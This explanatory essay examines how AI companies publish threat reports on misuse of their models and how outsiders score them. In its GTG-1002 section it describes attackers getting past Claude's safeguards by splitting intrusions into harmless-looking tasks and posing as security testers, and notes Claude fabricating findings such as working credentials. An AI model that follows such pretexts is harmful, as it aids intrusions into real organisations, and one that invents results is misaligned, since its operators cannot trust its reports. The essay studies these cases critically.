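# Corporate AI Threat Reporting: What Makes It Transparent, Accountable and Robust, and How to Measure It

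## What AI companies' threat reports are and how they are made

An AI threat report is a company's published account of the people or groups ("threat actors") it caught misusing its AI systems and what it did to stop them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Claude's maker Anthropic, covers suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Its cases span seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway opinion), surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). Most cases are written as short investigations that end with the company banning the accounts. Nearly all the evidence is on the company's own servers, so outsiders argue about how far to rely on these reports and how to tell a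 good one from one that merely looks responsible.

A threat report differs from an incident report, which notifies a regulator or other body that a specific harmful or dangerous event has occurred. The law often requires incident reports, which often stay confidential and may concern events caused by the company's own system rather than by a user. A model's safety documentation, usually a "system card" published with the model, describes what the model could do in tests and which safeguards surround it, whereas a threat report describes what people did with the model after release. Enforcement statistics are tables of counts, such as accounts banned in a quarter under each rule. Threat reports mostly describe individual cases instead and don't give totals.

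Companies do not always keep these documents apart. OpenAI's "Security" news page for August and September 2026 lists a threat report on a campaign to distil its models. It also lists a post on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a new model, and an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into that model-sharing platform during a test. The page does not list the company's August report on a Russian influence campaign, which OpenAI filed under "Global Affairs". OpenAI filed the October report under "Safety", so readers who want all the reports have to look in more than one section.

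### Who publishes them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing threat reports in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published that May, described five operations that the company had disrupted over three months and said that its services had not significantly increased their audiences. The reports have since covered a wider range of misuse, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a collection of cases published in February, includes both romance scams and Chinese "cyber special operations". The company has also published reports on single cases since July 2026, starting with OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a Cambodian fraud ring.

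Google has the steadiest schedule. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared in November 2025 as an update to an analysis from that January, and further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. For the May edition, the group drew on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google unit that companies hire after a break-in. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, and it also covers misuse of other firms' tools. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, followed by its long report in September 2026.

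Microsoft, Meta and xAI are harder to classify. Microsoft's threat intelligence unit reports on attackers in general, and Anthropic cites the unit's July 2026 account of a scheme to deliver malware through hotel WiFi. Meta has for years described networks of fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, a related practice, but one that concerns its social platforms. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to publish a regular series in 2026 on misuse of its own AI models.

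### From a flagged account to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Other companies seem to work much the same way, though few describe their process as plainly.

Anthropic detects suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Only the company sees the prompts, the answers, and the account and connection data. It also decides what the tools look for and how strong a signal must be before a person reads the conversation. Staffing also limits detection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. That story is about disturbing chats in general rather than state hackers, but a team with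 a backlog can miss either. Outside tips help a little. OpenAI, for example, began its Cambodian investigation after a lead from WhatsApp.

Investigators then work out what the actor was doing, and they can see more of this than anyone else. Anthropic could follow a Chinese-speaking group as the group's AI agents made thousands of calls to a decompiler, a tool that turns finished software back into readable code, to look for flaws in security appliances. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which showed the company what they were doing to avoid exposure.

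An AI company can see in detail how threat actors use its own model, but it has a limited view of the rest of their operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use several AI models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Each company decides how far to investigate activity outside its own model, and sometimes it goes quite far. For OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators checked 36 articles on the website of a supposed Israeli think tank that Russian accounts had been promoting, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

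Attribution is a judgement about who was behind an operation, with a stated level of confidence. It may identify only a country, or also an organisation or a named person. Anthropic gives the actors it tracks its own labels, such as GTG-10007 ("GTG" stands for Generative Threat Group), and says that group's members are "likely" in the Chinese city of Changsha. It says only that its attribution of a Russian espionage actor is "consistent with" public reporting that points to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. OpenAI found that two Chinese campaigns had posted some of the same images, but judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection conclusively. "Consistent with" is a much weaker claim than "is". The company chooses the wording and usually does not publish the account data behind it, so readers cannot tell whether it is too cautious or not cautious enough.

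Companies disrupt actors mostly by banning their accounts. A ban cuts the actor off from one company's model but leaves the actor's websites and social media channels running. The company decides when to ban, and waiting longer lets investigators learn more but also lets the actor continue. Actors can also use other people's accounts. One hacktivist in Anthropic's September report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The activity therefore appeared under the names of the legitimate customers whose keys had been stolen. It is mainly the company that can see whether an actor has returned under a new identity.

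Outsiders learn less about strengthening than about any other step. Anthropic says it uses findings to improve its policies, product safeguards and classifiers, which are programs that flag or block harmful requests. Google says its measures for Gemini include classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts. In the September cases, Anthropic mostly just says that it used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. More detail would help people get around the safeguards, which is a decent reason for being brief, but it would also let outsiders judge whether anything had changed.

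The last step is sharing, which Anthropic does with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public "when relevant". The company decides what is relevant to whom. A company makes a referral when it passes information about a user or operation to police, a government body or another company. Readers usually learn that a referral took place but little about its contents. Some laws now require companies to notify governments of certain incidents, but companies still choose which cases to include in their public reports. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

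Publishing a threat report can help other companies identify the actors they are investigating. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI credited a detailed Anthropic report with helping it make a connection it had missed, that the actor behind an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was the same one OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z".

### The October 2026 "false front" report

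OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is a good example of a finished threat report. It covers two influence operations, a Russian one that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". For each operation, it describes the actor first, then the activity under several headings, and finally the impact.

OpenAI could say that the Russian actor's accounts mostly used Russian and appeared to be based in Russia. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from that country. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company did not blame a specific group, but pointed to evidence of connections with Politology, an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch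 Yevgeny Prigozhin. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) gives some of the grounds. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. They had also claimed credit for stunts that others had already traced to that organisation, including an invented story that Argentina's president bought Cartier collars for his dogs. These claims are weaker evidence than they appear, because OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI seems right not to have blamed a specific group.

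Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it. They did use it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. The reports described a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which the operators appear to have run through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center employed real researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and according to Lautman it produced more than 60 articles.

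They claimed that in one scheme they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

OpenAI rates an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the operation has spread beyond its own accounts into public discussion. OpenAI put the August think tank in Category 3, which means activity on multiple platforms with some sign of reaching real audiences. Dark Clark got a 5, the first OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted. None of the first five operations scored above 2 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

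The new rating appears to rest on the Lima scheme. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place at a school, a Polish news report followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. Anyone can look up those articles, but the claim that Russian operators started the sequence depends on chat logs that OpenAI holds.

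In the Iranian half, the actor placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and a side effort in social media comments Category 2. OpenAI thought the actor looked like a firm working for hire but could not identify it. Antoniuk observed that OpenAI named none of the publications. NPR named two, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, and asked both for comment. Middle East Monitor has since taken down the author pages.

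The action taken has no separate heading. OpenAI banned both clusters of accounts and, as Bot Mutiny records, shared information with the relevant authorities.

### Traces, techniques and the ATT&CK catalogue

Reports on hacking include more technical detail, mostly of two kinds. The first is indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that others can search for in their own records, such as a domain name, an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Anthropic's September report includes some, such as attackers' internet addresses and a web domain that imitated the French national police. The second is tactics, techniques and procedures, which describe how an attacker works. In the same report, the Russian espionage actor broke into companies that run hotel WiFi, redirected guests' connections to its own servers and offered them malware there.

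Defenders can use an indicator immediately, but it stops being useful when the attacker changes servers or rewrites a file. AI has sped up these changes. The same Russian actor used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Descriptions of an attacker's methods stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot simply search a log for them.

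Most of the security industry describes attackers' methods with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as getting in or taking data out) and techniques (how the attacker does it), and gives each an ID so that two companies can tell whether they are describing the same thing. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity this way and found a category for every one. But the catalogue had no ID yet for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous actors, such as an AI running an attack from start to finish without human intervention, so a report that follows the catalogue can miss what is new about an AI case.

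### Transparency, accountability, robustness and cosmetic reporting

Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can see and understand what a company knows about misuse. Accountability is a company's obligation to explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A company can easily have one without the other. Anthropic's September report describes attackers' methods in great detail, but publishing it did not oblige the company to answer questions about what it left out. A confidential notice to a regulator with powers to investigate makes a company more accountable, but the public cannot see it.

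Robustness is how well a report's claims, and the practice of reporting, withstand checking, commercial pressure and time. A bare list of malicious domains that other firms find in their own logs is robust, but the public learns almost nothing from it. A vivid narrative can be fairly transparent but hard to check, and critics complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report was hard to check.

Cosmetic reporting improves a company's image without giving outsiders information that is usable, checkable or unflattering to the company. An example would be a statement that a firm "disrupted hundreds of malicious networks", with no case, trace or admission attached. OpenAI's October report does better. In it, the company disclosed the unflattering fact that an operation using ChatGPT had reached further than any other it had disrupted, although it added that AI had only made some of the workflows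 easier. Most reports similarly mix cosmetic and substantive reporting, and outsiders trying to judge the mix seldom know which cases the company left out.

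## The view that companies should be judged by what they publish

Outsiders can at least see what a company publishes, and several research groups judge AI companies mostly or entirely on that. They write a list of questions, look for the answers in the companies' public documents, and give credit only for what they find.

Anyone can repeat a check of this kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration, and publishes all 480 scores with a justification and references for each. Careful readers can even spot a mistake in the paper, whose abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) while its results table gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis firm, which has 0% in the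 text and 100% in the table. Palantir's overall score is also given as 37% in one place and 47% in another. Readers can trace this error to one company, which makes it much less worrying than a verdict nobody can check.

The method also works without the company's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, sent a survey to each of the nine AI companies graded in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, but the reviewers still graded them. A method that relied on interviews or internal records would have had to leave those four out.

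Giving companies credit for publishing also gives them a reason to report misuse. If outsiders ranked companies by the amount of known misuse instead, the company that looked hardest and published most would rank worst, and the safest policy would be to publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use among the company's achievements, even though each one describes people abusing OpenAI's own product.

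Judging companies by what they publish gives them no credit for good work they keep private. The usual defence is that companies decide what to publish, so they can raise their scores whenever they like. They also can't easily claim that publishing more is impossible when their competitors already do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks and found a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each point would score 54%.

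Repeated scoring also shows when a company weakens its commitments. In its draft plan of February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August, it had changed this to "may notify", and Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for this and similar changes. Few people would have noticed if no one had compared the two texts line by line.

Some evidence suggests that scorecards also have effects. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, which Ranking Digital Rights uses to score technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. The study is better evidence that campaigners like scorecards than that companies change because of them.

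### A count of thirty companies

The simplest way to judge companies by what they publish is to count how many disclose risks. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, did this in a review of thirty American and Chinese AI companies, summarised in *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025). It found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or consumers. It concluded that American threat reporting was far more "transparent, accountable, and robust" than Chinese reporting.

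The direction of the result is easy to believe. The Future of Life Institute's evidence for 2026 covers five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, and three Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published reports on misuse of their models, Meta and xAI had not, and the evidence lists no such report from any of the Chinese companies. That is also 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones, but with so few companies the exact match means little.

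The reliability of the 60% figure is much harder to judge because the public summary does not list the thirty companies or give the number from each country. If the percentage is exact, the number of American companies must be a multiple of five, so the figure could represent anything from 3 out of 5 companies to 15 out of 25. Reclassifying one company would change the result by 20 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. *The AI Threat Transparency Gap*, the American Security Project's web page for the full brief, has the same summary and none of these details.

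The summary also omits how the project chose the companies, what made a risk "novel" or information "detailed", whether anyone searched in Chinese, and how many people coded each company. These choices can change the result considerably. An earlier grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists Meta's reports on its social platforms but none for its frontier AI models. A coder who reads "products, services, or consumers" broadly might give Meta a yes, while a coder interested in AI models would give it a no. Among the Institute's five American companies, that decision would change the result from 60% to 80%.

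The American Security Project also has a stake in the answer. The brief comes from its AI Imperative 2030 programme, whose purpose is to advocate that "the open world – led by the U.S. – wins the AI race". The programme describes its research as "proving the importance of this global competition", and the first brief in the series was about DeepSeek's connections with the Chinese Communist Party. The project is open about what it wants, and its aims don't make the count wrong. But even an honest researcher's preference can easily influence which companies they pick or how generously they read a document, so readers have good reason to want the list of companies and the coding rules before they rely on the count.

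### What Chinese companies must tell the authorities

A count of public reports misses whatever a company tells only its government. The Future of Life Institute describes two binding Chinese rules that require companies to report to the authorities. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires companies to remove unlawful AI-generated content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report both the incident and any misuse by users. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect in January 2023, cover AI-generated and AI-altered media. They require companies to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and make a "timely" report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A third document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, encourages companies to share information about threats and vulnerabilities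 but does not require it.

A Chinese company could therefore report every fraud ring it found to the regulator and still count as a zero in the American Security Project's review. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) that binding incident reporting gives Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators.

The Future of Life Institute notes, however, that Article 14 of the Chinese rules has no direct connection to catastrophic or frontier-safety events and serves mainly to control information. Chinese law treats a good deal of political speech as unlawful, so the "misuse" in a company's report might be a dissident's essay rather than hacking.

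A legal duty to report also doesn't prove that companies report. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 entries on this point for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are identical, and they describe the two rules without mentioning anything the companies did. In a survey for an earlier edition, Z.ai told the Institute that it had contacts at the relevant government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them. This is some evidence, but it is self-reported.

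The American Security Project's result is therefore fairly sound as a finding about transparency, since a confidential notice in Beijing doesn't help a foreign company when the same fraudsters target its customers. It is weak as a finding about accountability, because counting publications cannot measure that.

### Three broader scorecards

Three larger projects publish far more of their working. They differ in what they score as well as in how they score it.

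| | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they score | Safety practices in general | Eight promises to the White House | Written plans for catastrophic risks |
| Companies | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| Questions | 37 indicators | 30 indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Evidence | Public material and a company survey | Companies' own public material | The plans alone |
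| Scale | Letter grades from a panel of seven | Yes or no | 0% to 100%, in seven steps |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety plans, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues. The rankings differ below the top two. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

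The Institute's results also complicate the contrast between America and China. The three companies that failed were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, scored slightly higher than xAI, although the Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

All three scorecards deal with threat reports only in passing. In the Institute's index, they fall under one of the ten indicators in the "information sharing" domain, the one on serious incidents and government notifications. Other indicators in that domain cover whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot), answered the Institute's own survey, and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Reviewers weigh the ten as they see fit, so Anthropic's B+ for information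 sharing is not a measure of how good its threat reports are.

The evidence behind that indicator also has gaps. The entry for Google lists one misuse report, from January 2025, although Google published three editions of its AI Threat Tracker between then and the Institute's cut-off date of 3 June 2026. Yusuf Mahmood had cited one of them in testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April. OpenAI's entry lists the same report on an Iranian influence operation twice, under May 2024 and again under August, and the earlier edition contains the same duplicate. These are small errors, and anyone can correct them because the evidence is public. But a company's score still depends partly on whether the scorer found the right page, and Google spreads its pages over several units.

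Two category names in the study of the White House commitments could mislead someone interested in threat reports. One is "public reporting", which covers what companies publish about their models, such as capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Companies averaged 64% in this category. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues observe that market forces clearly encourage companies to disclose capabilities. An average that combines both kinds of disclosure makes companies look more forthcoming about unwelcome information than they are.

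"Third-party reporting" concerns bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws in a system, not reporting by the company. The average score was 34%, and half of the 16 companies scored zero. The scorers read quite strictly. Salesforce runs a bounty programme but missed a point because it doesn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems.

They were more lenient elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average was 92%, for watermarking and related ways to trace AI-made images and audio. That figure is partly an artefact, because half of the companies made no image or audio models and most of those got the points automatically.

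The category closest to threat reporting is "information sharing", which covers exchanges with other companies and governments about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. Every company earned one of the category's four points by belonging to a consortium that the US government set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models for testing.

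Stelling and colleagues score promises, so a plan that says the company "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may". The criterion closest to threat reporting covers what a company commits to share with its peers and with governments. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each got 90% on it. G42 promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the UAE's government. SaferAI helped write G42's plan, which came third overall with 24%. The study discloses this, but it is awkward for a scorer to have helped write a plan it scores. The study covers no Chinese companies, because Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published the plan it promised, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not promised or published one.

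OpenAI's scores for information sharing vary widely depending on which documents are assessed. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for sharing information with peers and governments, because its plan mentions working with them but does not specify what it would tell them. Wang and colleagues gave it 100% for information sharing, based on its agreements and memberships. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a B- for the institute's own, much broader version of the category. All three scores can be correct, but someone who wanted to praise or attack OpenAI could pick whichever suited them.

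### Whether two scorers would agree

A scorecard that anyone can repeat is only useful if different people get similar results. The standard test is to have two people ("coders") score the same companies separately and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but this makes coders look better than they are, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

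kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two coders go through thirty companies and decide whether each publishes detailed threat information:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| First coder: no | 3 | 16 | 19 |
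| Total | 11 | 19 | 30 |

The two coders agree on 24 of the 30 companies, or 80%. Chance agreement depends on each coder's overall rate of yes and no answers. Each said yes to 11 companies and no to 19, so by chance they would both say yes 11/30 × 11/30 of the time, or about 13%, and both say no 19/30 × 19/30 of the time, or about 40%. Chance agreement is therefore about 53.6%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.57. This means the coders achieved a little over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A common rule of thumb from Landis and Koch (1977) labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

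Both coders in this example would also report that 11 of the 30 companies (37%) publish detailed information, even though they disagree about six of the 30. Matching percentages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual companies, and a company, customer or regulator would care about the individual results.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the coders had agreed on one yes and 23 noes and disagreed on the other six, with each saying yes to three, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.13. This is because two people who nearly always say no will often agree by chance. If both coders say no to every company in a group, as the American Security Project did for China, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Their perfect agreement cannot show that they would have recognised a yes.

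The White House study is the only one of the three larger projects that allows even a rough estimate of agreement beyond chance. Two members of its team scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Final scores were positive in about 53% of cases. If each coder also said yes about that often, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.51, which is moderate by Landis and Koch's labels. The team then settled the disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, coders need to decide what "empowers" means before they can reliably agree on whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team.

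In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed the scores for consistency. This probably improved the scores, but kappa cannot be calculated because the reviewers had already seen the first researcher's answers and so were not independent coders. The study publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, which lets readers dispute individual scores. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that the whole panel gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

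Even a perfect kappa would only show that coders apply a rule in the same way. If the rule wrongly counts Meta's reports about Facebook as AI threat reports, two careful coders will both make that mistake and still agree.

### What a score can show about practice

Scoring companies' public documents provides good evidence about what those documents contain. It can show that a company has published no account of misuse, that it says it "may" do what a competitor says it "will" do, or that it has removed a commitment from its documents since last year. If the public cannot find any report, the company is not being transparent with the public, whatever it does in private.

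Companies' publications are much weaker evidence of what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (much the same as a system card), despite having committed to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" because it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

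A score based on what a company publishes about threats cannot show how much misuse the company detects. A company with excellent investigators and cautious lawyers may publish little, and it would score lower than a company that catches only a small part of the misuse on its service but reports that part well.

A record of publishing reports also doesn't show that a company is obliged to publish them. The Future of Life Institute's entry for OpenAI lists nine reports on malicious use, going back to February 2024, but it also includes the company's survey answer that it has no written requirement to notify any external body. OpenAI had published these reports voluntarily for over two years, and its own policies would have let it stop. A scorer who looked only at the reports would have missed this, which came out only because OpenAI answered a survey question it was free to ignore.

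Readers of the final grades rarely see such details. When the Institute published its previous index in December 2025, *The Independent* headlined its story *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. The index mostly covers companies' policies and disclosures. It includes some tests of how models behave, but it does not rank the harm that companies' products do.

The incentive to disclose can also backfire once companies know how they are scored. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. In their study, the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria went to a company outside the five they regard as leading in AI capabilities. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out their commitments.

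Companies can face the same temptation when they write threat reports, and a yes-or-no count is the easiest kind of score to satisfy. Unless the coding rules require more, a company gets the same yes for a few polished stories as for a report full of indicators of compromise.

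## The view that a report must give evidence others can check and use

Network defenders would rate those two reports very differently. They want to know whether the same attackers are on their own systems, and they want someone outside the company to be able to test its claims.

Indicators of compromise help others check a report and use it. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that an organisation that finds these indicators in its own records can infer that it was a victim of the same campaign.

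Published indicators also let outsiders find mistakes. In *CISA mixup of IOC domains*, the network security company Netresec compared Google's list of indicators for a Chinese espionage group with an older list from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for a Russian military intelligence unit. The lists shared a surprising number of entries, and CISA's included a domain that nobody seems ever to have registered. Outsiders could not have noticed these problems if Google and CISA had published only a story and the name of a country.

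### The GTG-1002 report

The best-known dispute over missing evidence began on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. These included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

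The human operators had built a framework around Claude. They entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies used ordinary hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators approved the step from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

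The claim that drew most attention was that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. On its summary page, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. As evidence, Anthropic pointed out that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the activity, often several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone.

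These are good reasons to believe that the group automated most of the attack, but they aren't enough to calculate a percentage. Anthropic never said whether it was counting requests, steps or hours, and the percentage depends on which it counted. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. By time, the human share of the work in that example was between about 1% and 14%. If Anthropic had also counted the work of building the framework, the human share would have been larger.

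Anthropic did disclose that its own model, Claude, frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check everything. Murray suggests that this may explain why they succeeded against so few of their targets.

### What the critics wanted

The report contained no indicators of compromise. It listed types of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but did not name any specific tools or victims.

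Derek Johnson's CyberScoop article *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who complained that the report gave no indicators and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He concluded that the report held nothing defenders could act on. His second complaint slightly weakens the first, because defenders lose less from missing indicators if their products already detect the attackers' tools. But without indicators, they still can't tell whether this group attacked them.

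Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. She asked which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, how often humans had to step in, where the model had hallucinated and how reliable its output was. She thought defenders would learn more from prompts, code samples and failures. Indicators would not have provided this information. Unlike Beaumont, who wanted evidence about the attack, Easterly wanted evidence about the AI's part in it, which only Anthropic had.

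Other critics were ruder. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who listed what a threat report normally contains, including domains, file fingerprints, the origins and dates of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, a mapping to the ATT&CK catalogue and recommendations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who was worried by the report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Whether that accusation about motive is true doesn't depend on how much evidence Anthropic published, but it is harder to dismiss when readers have nothing to check.

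A small mistake showed how much readers depended on Anthropic. In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, the founder of a security firm, repeated Anthropic's statement that the attackers had made "thousands of requests per second". He pointed out that this would have cost a lot at standard prices, and asked how the group had paid for it and avoided detection. On 14 November, Anthropic corrected the figure to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a far lower rate. Bell was right to find the number odd, but he could not confirm the error without Anthropic's logs.

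Bell also listed the evidence he would expect for a claim like this: indicators that researchers can analyse, statements from victims, confirmation from a government, and validation by another security firm. He added, fairly, that such evidence takes time and that its absence on the first day didn't make the claims false.

A month earlier, in October 2025, the security firm Volexity described another group with apparent links to China and published both its indicators and its methods, according to The Stack. Volexity was highly confident that the group used AI language models, but it had to infer this from clues such as the pace of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, and it admitted that no single clue was conclusive. Anthropic, by contrast, had direct evidence of AI use but published almost nothing that would help anyone find the attack it reported.

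### Klein's reply

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered much of this in an interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Some defenders could therefore search for them, but outsiders can't tell how many defenders had them or whether the indicators were any good.

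Klein described a larger human role than the report did. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. Claude also had to wait at several points for a human to review its work, for example after it listed a target's assets and before it tested them for weaknesses. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," he said. This description is more useful than "80 to 90%", and Anthropic could easily have put it in the report.

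Klein also gave reasons for blaming China that the report had left out. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had more evidence that he could not share. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

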